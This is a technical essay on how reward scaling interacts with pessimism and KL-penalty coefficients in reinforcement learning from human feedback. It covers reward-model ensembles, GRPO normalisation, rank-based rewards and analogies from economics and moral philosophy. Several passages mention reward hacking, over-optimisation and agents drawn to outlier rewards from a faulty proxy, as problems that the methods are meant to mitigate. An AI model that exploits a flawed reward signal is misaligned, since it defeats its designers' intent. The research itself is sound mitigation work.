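Suppose an agent's estimate of an action's reward has mean m and standard deviation σ, where σ measures uncertainty about that action's reward, not the spread of rewards across actions. One rule scores the action at m − kσ and another at m − hσ², where k and h are pessimism coefficients. A third rule uses the lowest estimate in a set, such as the scores from an ensemble of reward models. Under each rule, the agent picks the action with the highest score.

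If every reward r becomes c·r + d, with c positive, the mean becomes cm + d, the standard deviation cσ and the variance c²σ². The first two scores become

(cm + d) − k·cσ = c·(m − kσ) + d

(cm + d) − h·c²σ² = c·(m − (hc)·σ²) + d.

The standard-deviation rule ranks actions as before, so k is a pure number. The variance rule now behaves as if h were c times as large, so the designer has to divide h by c to restore the old behaviour. Variance is in squared units of reward, so h has units of one over reward. The worst-case rule has no coefficient to convert, and its ranking stays the same because the lowest estimate also becomes c times its old value plus d.

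Some methods measure uncertainty without using rewards, for instance by how unusual a response is for the reward model. The coefficient then has units of reward, like β and λ. In general, if multiplying the rewards by c multiplies the uncertainty measure by cᵖ, the designer has to multiply the coefficient by c¹⁻ᵖ to keep the agent equally cautious.

| Uncertainty measure | Unit of the coefficient | Conversion | Effect of larger rewards if unconverted |
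| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unusualness of the response | reward per unit of unusualness | multiply by c | less cautious |
| Standard deviation of reward | none | none | no change |
| Variance of reward | one over reward | divide by c | more cautious |

For example, plan X has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, while plan Y has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Setting | Score of X | Score of Y | Choice |
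| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k = 1.2 | 5.2 | 5.8 | Y |
| k = 1.2, rewards ten times larger | 52 | 58 | Y |
| h = 0.1 | 8.4 | 6.9 | X |
| h = 0.1, rewards ten times larger | −60 | 60 | Y |
| h = 0.01, rewards ten times larger | 84 | 69 | X |

With h at 0.1, the agent already becomes indifferent between the plans when the rewards double.

A rule can be unaffected by a change of units and still make poor choices. Suppose the figures for X and Y come from two reward models, one scoring X at 14 and Y at 8, the other scoring both at 6. Neither model scores X below Y, yet the agent with k = 1.2 picks Y, because the standard deviation counts deviations above the mean as well as below it.

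### The worst case depends on the set

The worst-case rule has no coefficient, but the designer still controls its caution by choosing which models to include. Suppose five models score X. If four give 12 and one gives 2, the mean is 10, the standard deviation is 4 and the worst case is 2. If four give 8 and one gives 18, the mean and standard deviation are unchanged but the worst case is 8. With five models, the lowest score can be anywhere from half a standard deviation to two standard deviations below the mean. Adding models can lower the lowest score but never raise it. If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of fifty is 2.25 below.

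The models also need a common zero. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, which determine only the difference between the answers' scores. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the constant added to a prompt's scores can therefore differ between models, which makes the minimum and the median across models meaningless. In the two-model example, adding 8 to the second model's scores changes none of the preferences it predicts. But both models then score X at 14, while Y gets 8 and 14, so the worst case favours X instead of being a tie.

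The standard deviation has the same problem. It falls from 4 to 0 for X and rises from 1 to 3 for Y, so the agent with k = 1.2 switches to X. Only the ranking by mean is unaffected, because X's lead stays at 3. Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constants by adding a small training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) instead centres each model's rewards on the data before taking the minimum.

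### Increasing functions

If a designer applies the same strictly increasing function to every model's scores, the lowest score for each action stays the lowest, so the worst-case rule ranks actions as before. Ranking actions by their median or second-lowest score also gives the same order as before. All three are quantiles of the models' scores, and their rankings stay the same for the same reason that the rankings of Rostek's quantile maximiser do. An agent that weighs these scores against a KL penalty will still respond to the spacing between them.

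The standard-deviation rule fails the test. Take the version of X with scores of 12, 12, 12, 12 and 2, and suppose the models score Y at 7.5, 7.5, 7.5, 7.5 and 5, which gives Y its mean of 7 and standard deviation of 1. Squaring every score gives X a mean of 116 and a standard deviation of 56, and gives Y a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 12.5. With k = 1.2, the agent now scores X at 48.8 and Y at 35, so it switches from Y to X.

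Raising k above 1.52 would restore the choice of Y, but it would change the agent's choice in some other tasks. If the scores for X are instead 8, 8, 8, 8 and 18, the agent with k = 1.2 originally prefers X to a certain reward of 5. After squaring, it keeps that preference only if k is below 0.875, so no rule for converting k can preserve both choices.

The variance rule has no conversion either. With h = 0.1, the agent prefers a certain 8.5 to the X with one low score, and prefers the X with one high score to a certain 8.3. Once the scores are squared, the first preference requires h to be above 0.0139 and the second requires it to be below 0.0044, so no value of h preserves both.

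### Larger rewards can push β and h in opposite directions

Many agents have both a KL coefficient and a pessimism coefficient. If the base policy takes X and Y equally often, β is 5 and h is 0.1, the agent takes X 57 per cent of the time. If the rewards become ten times larger and the coefficients stay the same, it almost never takes X. The larger rewards weaken the KL penalty relative to the rewards, so the agent departs further from the base policy. They also strengthen the variance penalty, so the agent favours the plan it is surer about. To restore the old behaviour, a designer has to multiply β by ten and divide h by ten.

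Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, tie the two coefficients together. They imagine an adversary who chooses the reward distribution but incurs a cost of β for each nat by which it departs from the agent's beliefs. The worst that the adversary can do gives an action the score

−β·ln E[ exp(−r/β) ],

where E is the average over the agent's beliefs about r. As β grows, this approaches the mean. As β shrinks to zero, it approaches the lowest reward that the agent considers possible. If the beliefs follow a normal distribution, the earlier formula for ln Z, with the sign of the rewards reversed, makes the score exactly

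m − σ²/(2β).

This is the variance rule with h = 1/(2β), so a β of 5 gives the h of 0.1 used above, and multiplying β by c divides h by c. Using one coefficient for both roles has a drawback, because raising β keeps the agent closer to the base policy but makes it less pessimistic about the reward. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two roles are distinct and that designers may want to set them separately.

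If the beliefs are not normally distributed, the variance rule can be too pessimistic. With rewards ten times larger and h still at 0.1, the rule gives the X with one low score a value of −60, although the lowest score from any model is 20. The adversary's formula gives 28. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because a handful of models provides little information about the finer shape of the distribution. Even the variance is uncertain by about 71 per cent when estimated from five models.

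### Risk aversion in economics

Economists use a measure of caution with the same unit as h. In the 1960s Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt each defined a person's absolute risk aversion as −u″(x)/u′(x), where u is the person's utility and x an amount of money. This is the proportional rate at which the value of an extra dollar falls as the person gets richer, so its unit is one over dollars. For someone whose absolute risk aversion is a constant A, a normally distributed gamble with mean m and variance σ² is worth as much as a certain payment of m − Aσ²/2. The variance coefficient h is therefore half of A.

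Multiplying the utility function by a positive constant leaves the coefficient of absolute risk aversion, A, unchanged. Raskin and Cochran (1986), in *Interpretations and Transformations of Scale for the Pratt-Arrow Absolute Risk Aversion Coefficient*, found that agricultural economists had wrongly taken this to mean that A also stays the same when the units of money change. If one US dollar buys 1.5 Australian dollars, an aversion of 0.0001 per US dollar is 0.0000667 per Australian dollar. For a farmer whose income all comes from one crop on 100 acres, 0.0001 per dollar of farm income is 0.01 per dollar of income per acre. Published upper limits for "almost risk neutral" behaviour ran from 0.000001 to 0.005, but the studies measured outcomes as different as hog prices and yearly farm income.

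Failing to convert a risk-aversion coefficient to the units of the returns can lead to bad advice. Raskin and Cochran ranked ten ways of irrigating cotton in Arkansas, using returns per acre but risk aversion per dollar of whole-farm income. When they put both on the same scale, the best set of strategies changed in all four ranges of risk aversion. For the two most risk-averse groups, the strategy that had ranked first dropped out of the top four.

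Like k, relative risk aversion, which is x times absolute risk aversion, has no unit. But it requires money to have a true zero, which k does not. A person whose utility is the logarithm of money has a relative risk aversion of 1 and prefers a certain $2.20 to an even chance of $1 or $4. The preference stays the same if all the amounts double, but if every amount rises by $10, the person takes the gamble. An agent with a fixed k would make the same choice before and after either change.

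### Ensembles of reward models

In an early study, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared these rules on language models. They trained five 44-million-parameter reward models on preferences from a 7-billion-parameter reward model that stood in for human judges. They then sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt and selected one by the ensemble's mean, its lowest score, or its mean minus 0.5 times the variance. All three rules beat single reward models on the larger model's scores, by up to about 30 per cent, or up to about 75 per cent when a quarter of the preference labels were flipped. With flipped labels, selecting by the mean eventually lowered the larger model's score, but the two pessimistic rules avoided this decline.

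The coefficient of 0.5 is in units of one over reward, and flipping labels changes the reward scale. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a reward model that predicts labels accurately assigns a probability of at most 75 per cent to any preference. Under the usual Bradley-Terry formula, its scores for two answers then differ by at most ln 3, or 1.10, a limit that doesn't apply without flips. The same 0.5 may therefore produce different amounts of caution in the two experiments. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable coefficients worked well, so the difference may not have mattered much here.

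The ensembles also reduced the need for a KL penalty. In reinforcement learning with flipped labels, a single reward model needed a KL coefficient of 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation, a penalty large enough to noticeably reduce performance. With either pessimistic rule, 0.01 was enough. This comparison of coefficients is more informative than most because all the reward models had the same design and training data.

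Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, tested a standard-deviation penalty and a variance penalty, using the letter k for both coefficients. The two gave similar results, though variance was perhaps slightly better. Equal values of k don't mean equal caution, since the two penalties match only for responses with a standard deviation of 1.

Even the unitless k depends on what the standard deviation describes. Coste and colleagues measured disagreement between models, which doesn't shrink systematically as an ensemble grows. When Yang and colleagues combined several models, they measured uncertainty about the models' average, assuming independent errors. With five equally uncertain models, that standard deviation is 2.24 times smaller than a single model's, so the same k gives a smaller penalty.

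No coefficient helps if the models share a mistake, because their disagreement is then zero. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, from five pretraining runs. Ensembles drawn from different runs did better than ensembles drawn from a single run, but both kinds still rewarded some of the same faults, such as overly long summaries. In their tests, the worst-case rule did worse than the mean, the median, and the mean minus one standard deviation. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a finding by Gleave and Irving that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error.

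### Penalties tied to the size of the reward

Direct preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its implicit rewards are the log-ratios of the model's probabilities to those of its starting version, multiplied by β. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) added a penalty based on how much five separate reward models disagreed. Because those models' scores are unlikely to be on the same scale as the implicit rewards, the paper rescaled the penalty to a chosen share of the mean implicit reward, which it tracked with a moving average. A share of about 30 per cent corresponded to one standard deviation.

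The share has no units, but the penalty it sets depends on where zero lies on the implicit reward scale. The implicit rewards all start at zero because training has not yet changed the model, so a penalty defined as a share of their mean also starts at zero. The paper's formula for the subtracted penalty uses one minus the share, so the code is worth checking before anyone copies the setting.

Houliston and colleagues got better results by multiplying each implicit reward by a factor based on its uncertainty than by subtracting a penalty. They set the factor from the average uncertainty, so changing the units of uncertainty has no effect. On 500 test prompts, ordinary training gave a mean reward of −0.001. Subtracted penalties at 10, 30 and 50 per cent gave −0.005, 0.021 and −0.015, while the multiplied versions gave 0.056, 0.099 and 0.097.

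*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also discounts rewards for uncertainty instead of subtracting a penalty. Discounting requires a reward scale with a true zero, and it can make an uncertain action look better when the reward is negative. For example, if uncertainty halves a reward of −10, the reward rises to −5.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. They use its squared error, which measures how unusual a response is, as the uncertainty. This error is not in reward units, so they first divide both rewards and errors by their standard deviations. Even with standardised units, the best weight still differed between tasks. On school mathematics problems with 512 candidates per question, selecting by reward alone gave 71.2 per cent correct answers,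 selecting by uncertainty alone gave 79.8, and putting a weight of 0.8 on the uncertainty gave 81.0. On a different set of reasoning tasks, uncertainty alone gave 22.1 per cent correct, against 11.0 for a combination of the two.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the worst case into the reward model. They train it to give low scores, relative to a reference policy, to the responses that best-of-n would select, while still predicting people's recorded preferences. A coefficient of 10 on the prediction loss limits how far the scores can fall. This coefficient is the method's caution parameter. Its unit is reward per nat of prediction loss, and raising it makes the reward model less pessimistic.

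They then trained a language model to write summaries with no KL penalty. Another language model preferred its summaries to human ones 40.8 per cent of the time when it was trained with the pessimistic reward model, and 7.2 per cent with the ordinary one. Adding a KL penalty to the ordinary reward model raised that to 40.2 per cent, so pessimism could replace the KL penalty here but did little better.

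## Putting rewards on a common scale

A designer who wants one β to work on several tasks can convert the rewards instead of adjusting β for each task. If each task's rewards are divided by a measure of their spread, it no longer matters whether they came in points or in thousands of points. Replacing rewards with their ranks also cancels the effect of squaring them. Both methods have drawbacks, mostly because the designer has to estimate the spread or the ranks from samples.

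Let S(r) be a measure of spread that grows in step with the rewards, so that S(c·r + d) = c·S(r) for every positive c. The standard deviation has this property, and so does the gap between two percentiles. Dividing the transformed rewards by their own spread gives

(c·r + d) / (c·S(r)) = r/S(r) + d/(c·S(r)).

The last term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect what the agent does. A fixed β therefore produces the same behaviour as before. In units of the original reward, the KL coefficient is β·S(r), so dividing by S(r) applies the conversion rule automatically.

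| What the designer does to the rewards | Changes that cancel |
| --- | --- |
| Divide by one standard deviation for the whole task | The same positive affine transformation on every prompt |
| Divide by one percentile range for the whole task | The same positive affine transformation on every prompt |
| Divide by a separate standard deviation for each prompt | A different positive affine transformation on each prompt |
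| Replace with ranks, prompt by prompt | A different strictly increasing function on each prompt |

### Spread under the base policy

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used the first method in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early paper on reward training for language models. They shifted and scaled the reward model's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the base policy's responses.

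When rewards are divided by a single standard deviation for all prompts, differences in average reward between prompts affect the relative strength of the KL penalty. Suppose the rewards are 0 and 1 on one prompt and 10 and 11 on another, all equally common. The standard deviation is 0.5 within each prompt but about 5 across both. The difference between the prompts has no bearing on which response is better, and reward models trained on comparisons leave it arbitrary. But dividing by 5 instead of 0.5 makes the KL penalty ten times as strong relative to the reward.

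The division doesn't cancel changes in spacing either. In the four-action example the rewards already have a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, so with β = 1 the agent still picks "reckless" 43 per cent of the time. Squaring the rewards raises the standard deviation to 2.76, and the agent then picks "reckless" 61 per cent of the time with the division and 98.5 per cent without it. Outliers cause more trouble. If a faulty proxy gives "reckless" a reward of a million, the standard deviation rises to 300,000. After division, the agent picks "reckless" 76 per cent of the time and treats the other three actions as almost equally good, because their rewards differ by less than 0.00001.

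Researchers training agents on Atari games usually clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, which makes a 10-point gain look the same as a 1,000-point gain. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) introduced an alternative called PopArt, which keeps a running mean and spread of the agent's returns and uses them to normalise the targets that the agent's network learns to predict. Whenever these statistics change, PopArt adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions stay the same in game points. The unit therefore depends on the agent's recent experience and can change a good deal as the agent improves.

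### Groups of answers to one prompt

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, measures the spread separately for each prompt. The model writes a group of answers, and each answer's reward becomes an advantage,

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − group mean ) / group standard deviation.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, note that shifting or scaling the rewards leaves the advantages unchanged. In a group of two, the better answer always gets +1 and the worse one −1, so applying any strictly increasing function to the rewards also leaves the advantages unchanged. In larger groups, the advantages also depend on the spacing between rewards. In a setting where an answer's reward depends on the rest of its group, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) found that dividing by the standard deviation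 of the group's rewards changed the probabilities that training settled on by up to 0.19, and that this distortion did not steadily rise or fall with group size.

When answers simply pass or fail, and a fraction p of them pass, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). A coefficient of β on the advantages then amounts to β·√(p(1 − p)) on the raw rewards, which is half of β at a pass rate of 50 per cent and about a tenth of β at 1 per cent. GRPO measures p under the current model, so this balance shifts during training. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out how, for an idealised version in which each round of training finds the exact optimum. Leaving out a small smoothing constant, the pass rate after round n satisfies

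ln( pₙ/(1 − pₙ) ) = ln( p₀/(1 − p₀) ) + 1/( β·√( pₙ₋₁(1 − pₙ₋₁) ) ),

where p₀ is the base policy's pass rate. Take p₀ = 0.1 and β = 1. The first round raises the pass rate to 76 per cent. This widens the spread from 0.30 to 0.43, so the reward counts for less against the KL penalty, and the second round brings the pass rate back down to 53 per cent. It settles at about 45 per cent, with a divergence of 0.41 nats. If the designer had kept dividing by the base policy's spread, the pass rate would have stayed at 76 per cent and the divergence at 1.21 nats. The same β therefore allows three times as much divergence under one way of measuring the spread as under the other.

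Even with the standard deviation held at its starting value, β determines the divergence only roughly. For standardised rewards, the formula σ²/(2β²) becomes 1/(2β²). *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also derives this result for pass-or-fail rewards at every pass rate, but it is accurate only when β is large. At β = 10, base policies that pass 10 and 50 per cent of the time end up with divergences of 0.006 and 0.005 nats. At β = 1, the divergences are 1.21 and 0.33 nats, because the two reward distributions have different shapes and standardising does not remove that difference.

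Dividing by a different number on each prompt also changes how the agent weighs one prompt against another. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that with pass-or-fail rewards GRPO in effect maximises the average of 2·arcsin(√p) instead of the average pass rate. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) reaches much the same formula. The derivative of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), the same factor the division introduces. Raising a prompt's pass rate from 1 to 2 per cent increases the function by 0.083, while raising it from 50 to 51 per cent increases it by only 0.020.

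The order of operations also matters. Some implementations subtract the KL penalty from each answer's reward before dividing by the group's spread. The effect of β then still depends on the reward scale, since multiplying the original rewards by ten shrinks the penalty's share of the total. This order can also make β irrelevant when every answer in a group is correct, because the answers then differ only in penalty, and the division scales those differences to the same overall size whether β is large or tiny. Yao and colleagues observed training collapse with this arrangement and recommend normalising the reward before applying the penalty.

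If all the rewards in a group are equal, the standard deviation is zero and the advantage is 0/0. Vojnovic and Yun set it to zero, so only the KL penalty acts on that group. Equal rewards are common on hard problems. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time gets every answer wrong in 92 per cent of groups of eight. When exactly one of the eight is right, the group's standard deviation is 0.33, although the true standard deviation for that problem is 0.10. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that discarding the groups with equal rewards biases the advantages in the remaining groups, and that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias without removing it.

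Mroueh avoids dividing by zero by adding a small constant to the variance. The constant is in squared units of reward, so once the rewards are small enough for it to matter, the method no longer cancels a change of scale. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyses the alternative of adding made-up failures to a group whose answers are all correct. With eight correct answers, one made-up failure gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.33, and eight give each 0.97. The number of made-up failures is therefore a second setting for the strength of the reward. According to the paper, a larger advantage doesn't lead to better performance.

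Some designers no longer divide rewards by the group's standard deviation. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that, after the mean is subtracted, this division makes rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 look the same as rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. In its tests on graded rewards, subtracting the mean and multiplying by a fixed 6 gave faster improvement and higher peak rewards. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a model to plan driving trajectories, dropped the division because unsafe situations produced more varied rewards, and so GRPO gave them less weight. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the division had been at least doubling the reward signal. Without it, the KL penalty would have dominated at a β tuned for the larger signal, so *Plan-R1* added a fixed scaling constant to restore the balance.

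### A percentile range across 150 tasks

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduces DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. The agent's objective includes a bonus for randomness with a coefficient of 0.0003. Apart from a constant, this bonus equals a penalty on KL divergence from a policy that chooses actions uniformly, so the coefficient is a kind of β. To keep the coefficient fixed, DreamerV3 divides returns by the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles, averaged over recent training.

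DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, robot control and Minecraft, with this coefficient and all its other settings unchanged. When the researchers removed or replaced one stabilising technique at a time on 14 tasks, normalising returns mattered second most, after the way the agent trained its model of the environment. This is good evidence that the normalisation helps an agent whose settings nobody retunes, but weaker evidence about the coefficient itself, because the tests compared scores and did not search for the best coefficient on each task with and without the normalisation.

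An outlier that appears in fewer than 5 per cent of returns barely changes the percentile gap, so it doesn't shrink the differences between ordinary outcomes as it would if the scale were the standard deviation. But if a faulty proxy occasionally gives a reward of a million, that reward is still enormous after normalisation, and the agent has a strong incentive to pursue it.

Rare rewards can reduce the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile returns to zero, as when an agent succeeds less than 5 per cent of the time and otherwise earns nothing. DreamerV3 therefore divides by the gap only when it is above 1, which avoids amplifying noise in tasks where little has happened yet. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) sets a similar floor on GRPO's standard deviation once nearly all attempts at a task succeed and differ mainly in efficiency. Below such a floor, the coefficient is again in units of reward.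 In DreamerV3, a task whose returns span 0.1 gets ten times as much encouragement to act randomly, relative to that span, as a task whose returns span 1.

### Ranks under the base policy

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* replaces each response's reward with its rank u, the share of the base policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. The method, QRPO, then maximises the average rank minus β times the KL divergence.

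If rewards are continuous, so that ties never occur, a response from the base policy has a 30 per cent chance of landing in the bottom 30 per cent, and likewise for every other percentage. Its rank is therefore uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best policy multiplies each base probability by exp(u/β)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(u/β) under the base policy:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(u/β) du = β·( exp(1/β) − 1 ).

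Neither the prompt, nor the reward model, nor the base policy appears in this expression. The divergence follows from it. Under the best policy the average rank is 1/(1 − exp(−1/β)) − β, or very nearly 1 − β when β is small, and

KL = (average rank)/β − ln Z ≈ ln(1/β) − 1.

When rewards are replaced by their ranks, the agent's KL divergence from the base policy at β = 0.1 is 1.30 nats in every task with continuous rewards, and its responses rank on average at the 90th percentile of the base policy's. At β = 0.01 the divergence is 3.61 nats. A coefficient on ranks is therefore a reward-free parameter and, unlike a coefficient on standardised rewards, determines the divergence exactly.

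Knowing Z also lets QRPO train on one response at a time. For raw rewards, Z is usually impractical to estimate. If the rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and β = 0.1, an estimate would take more than 10⁴⁰ samples per prompt, because a few very high rewards dominate the average. Methods such as direct preference optimisation therefore compare two responses, so that Z cancels. QRPO instead adjusts the model until β·ln(model probability / base policy probability) for a response equals u − β·ln Z. At β = 0.1, β·ln Z is 0.77, so training raises the probability of responses above the 77th percentile and lowers the rest.

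The experiments covered chat and programming, with 225 trained models for each of four methods. On programming problems, where the reward was the share of test cases passed, the initial model scored 20.9 per cent. REBEL, which fits differences between raw rewards, raised this to 26.1, direct preference optimisation to 30.2, and QRPO to 32.7. On a chat benchmark that corrects for length, QRPO had a small lead with a Llama model (50.6 per cent against 49.2 for the next best on one dataset) and roughly tied with a Mistral model. Because the settings were tuned for each method, these scores show that training on ranks works well but are weak evidence on whether β carries over.

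When the researchers moved from chat to programming, they raised the range of β they searched for REBEL a hundredfold, by a factor of ten because reward differences were about ten times larger and by another ten because they wanted more caution on a harder task. They raised QRPO's range only tenfold, from 0.0003–0.003 to 0.003–0.03. Ranking the rewards removed the need to adjust for the change of units, but the researchers still had to judge how much caution the new task required.

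### Functions applied to the ranks

A designer can reshape the ranks with a further increasing function f, so that the agent maximises f(u) minus the penalty. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* proves that the choice of f hardly matters at small β, provided that f is smooth, with a finite value and a positive slope at the top rank, and that the designer scales β in proportion to that slope. With a small β, the agent chooses almost entirely from the top ranks, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over such a short stretch. Squaring the ranks doubles the slope at the top, so β must double too. With β = 0.1 for plain ranks and 0.2 for squared ranks, the divergences from the base policy are 1.30 and 0.98 nats. With 0.01 and 0.02, they are 3.61 and 3.58.

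In preliminary experiments, the logarithms of the ranks nevertheless worked slightly worse than plain ranks. In practice, training stops before it reaches the best policy, and the shape of f can affect the course of training.

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) chooses f to suit the way people will use the model. It starts from a calibrated reward, the probability that a response beats a random one from the base policy, with a tie counting as half a win. Like QRPO's rank, this reward is uniformly distributed when rewards are continuous, and applying a strictly increasing function to the score doesn't change it. The paper proves that for any f and β, the divergence doesn't depend on the reward model or the base policy. If users will draw four responses and keep the best, f(u) = exp(10u) works better than plain ranks. Training with functions of this kind gave best-of-four win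 rates up to 3 per cent higher than those of earlier methods on helpfulness and up to 8 per cent higher on summaries.

This is compatible with QRPO's result, because exp(10u) is nearly linear only within the top few per cent of ranks, and β would have to be small enough to keep the agent there. Its slope at the top is about 220,000, against 1 for plain ranks, so a designer has to convert a β chosen for one function before using it with the other.

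### Noisy ranks and tied rewards

To find a response's rank, the designer has to sample from the base policy and score the samples. With n samples, the estimate for a response of true rank u has a standard deviation of √(u(1 − u)/n). For a median response, this is 0.29 with three samples and 0.05 with a hundred. Balashankar and colleagues used a hundred, and their bound limits the error in every rank for a given prompt to 0.14, with 95 per cent confidence. At β = 0.1, an error of that size could multiply a response's weight by almost four.

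QRPO used as few as one sample per prompt, which makes every estimated rank either 0 or 1. This worked when the training responses came from a stronger model, because most of their true ranks were near 1. When the responses came from the base policy, performance rose steadily with more samples. None of these sample sizes is large enough for very small values of β. At β = 0.001, the best policy concentrates on roughly the top thousandth of responses, and a hundred samples are too few to distinguish the top thousandth from the top hundredth. Once a model has improved far beyond its base policy, nearly all its responses rank near 1, and the designer has to measure ranks against a newer model to separate them.

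The exact formula does not hold when rewards can tie. In the four-action example, the ranks are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, and at β = 0.1 the divergence is 1.01 nats instead of the formula's 1.30. For rewards with only a few possible values, *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* recommends estimating how often each value occurs for each prompt and computing Z from those estimates.

With pass-or-fail rewards, the best policy can depend heavily on how ties are ranked. If the base policy solves a problem with probability p, QRPO's definition gives a correct answer rank 1 and a wrong one rank 1 − p, a gap of p. The InfAlign definition gives them ranks 1 − p/2 and (1 − p)/2, so the gap is always one half. When p is 1 per cent and β = 0.1, the best policy solves the problem 1.1 per cent of the time under QRPO's definition and 60 per cent under InfAlign's. The two definitions lead to the same best policy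 when p is one half.

### A common unit for moral theories

Philosophers have also looked for a common scale, to compare moral theories. Someone unsure which of several theories is right might choose the option with the highest expected value across them, but each theory may score options on its own interval scale, with no fixed rate for converting one theory's units into another's. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, argue for rescaling the theories' scores so that they all have the same variance.

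Their guiding idea is that equally credible theories should have equal influence. An older proposal equalises the range from best to worst, so the two extreme options set the unit and those in between have no effect, whereas variance depends on every option. If X and Y are the scores of two options drawn at random, the average of (X − Y)² is exactly twice the variance, so equalising variances gives a choice between two random options the same average squared importance under each theory. For theories that only rank options, MacAskill has defended the Borda rule, which scores an option by the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. Apart from a shift and a change of scale, the InfAlign calibrated reward is a Borda score over options supplied by the base policy.

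Variance depends on which options are listed. This is the main difficulty with the proposal, besides the complaint that it ignores how much is at stake under each theory. Suppose one theory scores options A, B and C at 10, 0 and 0, and an equally credible one scores them at 0, 10 and 5. When each theory's scores are scaled to a variance of 1, A totals 2.12 and B totals 2.45, so B wins. Now add an option D, which the first theory scores at 0 and the second at −50. Nobody would choose D, but it inflates the second theory's variance. B's total drops to 0.42 and A's rises to 2.31, so A wins.

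Measuring variance over all conceivable options, instead of only those on offer, would prevent this reversal, but it requires choosing how much weight each option gets. A designer training a language model can take the weights from the base policy. The unit then depends on the base policy. If that policy rarely produces bad responses, its rewards have a narrower spread, and the same β permits a larger departure from it for the same gain in raw reward.

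## Fixing the result and letting the coefficient adjust

A designer can also make a setting portable without changing the rewards, by specifying a result and letting the coefficient adjust. The result might be that the agent stays about half a nat from the base policy, or that 90 per cent of its answers pass a test. Neither target is measured in units of reward. A controller, much like a thermostat, then raises or lowers the penalty coefficient until the agent meets the target. If all the rewards become ten times larger, the coefficient ends up ten times larger too, and the target stays the same.

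The reward scale can still determine how long the controller takes to reach the target and how the agent behaves in the meantime.

### A controller for KL divergence

Ziegler and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that models trained with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended up at quite different KL divergences from the base policy, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β during training. At each update, the controller works out the relative error,

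e = (KL − target)/target,

cuts it off at −0.2 and 0.2, and replaces β with

β·(1 + K·e).

β rises when the divergence is above the target, and the stronger penalty pulls the agent back; β falls when the divergence is below the target. The constant K sets how fast β changes. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), which reuses the rule, generally sets K to 0.2, so β changes by at most 4 per cent per update.

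In the four-action example, β = 1 gives a divergence of 0.536 nats. If we take that as the target, multiply the rewards by ten, and start β at 1 again, the divergence is initially 2.30 nats, more than four times the target. We assume that the agent finds the best policy for each new β before the next update. At first e is at its upper limit, so β rises by 4 per cent at each update. It passes 9 after 57 updates, and then the steps get smaller as the error shrinks. β settles at 10, where the agent picks "reckless" 43 per cent of the time, as it did with the original rewards.

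β settles there because, as with a KL budget, multiplying the rewards by c also multiplies the β that meets the target by c. The error e is a ratio of nats to nats, so it has no units, and neither does K. The starting value of β is the only part of this controller that has reward units. If the designer had also multiplied it by ten, β would have been exactly ten times its old value at every update, and the agent would have behaved identically throughout.

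Schulman and colleagues used a coarser rule for the versions of PPO that adjust β, where the target applies to the divergence from the previous policy. The rule doubles β if the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target and halves it if the divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5. They report that updates rarely miss the target by a wide margin, and that β adjusts quickly when they do.

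Doubling changes β quickly, but the rule stops as soon as the divergence is within tolerance. In the four-action example with tenfold rewards, the rule raises β from 1 to 8 in three steps. The divergence is then 0.77 nats, just inside the upper limit of 0.80, so β stays at 8 and the agent picks "reckless" 52 per cent of the time. The agent behaves differently than before with the same target because β can only take the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

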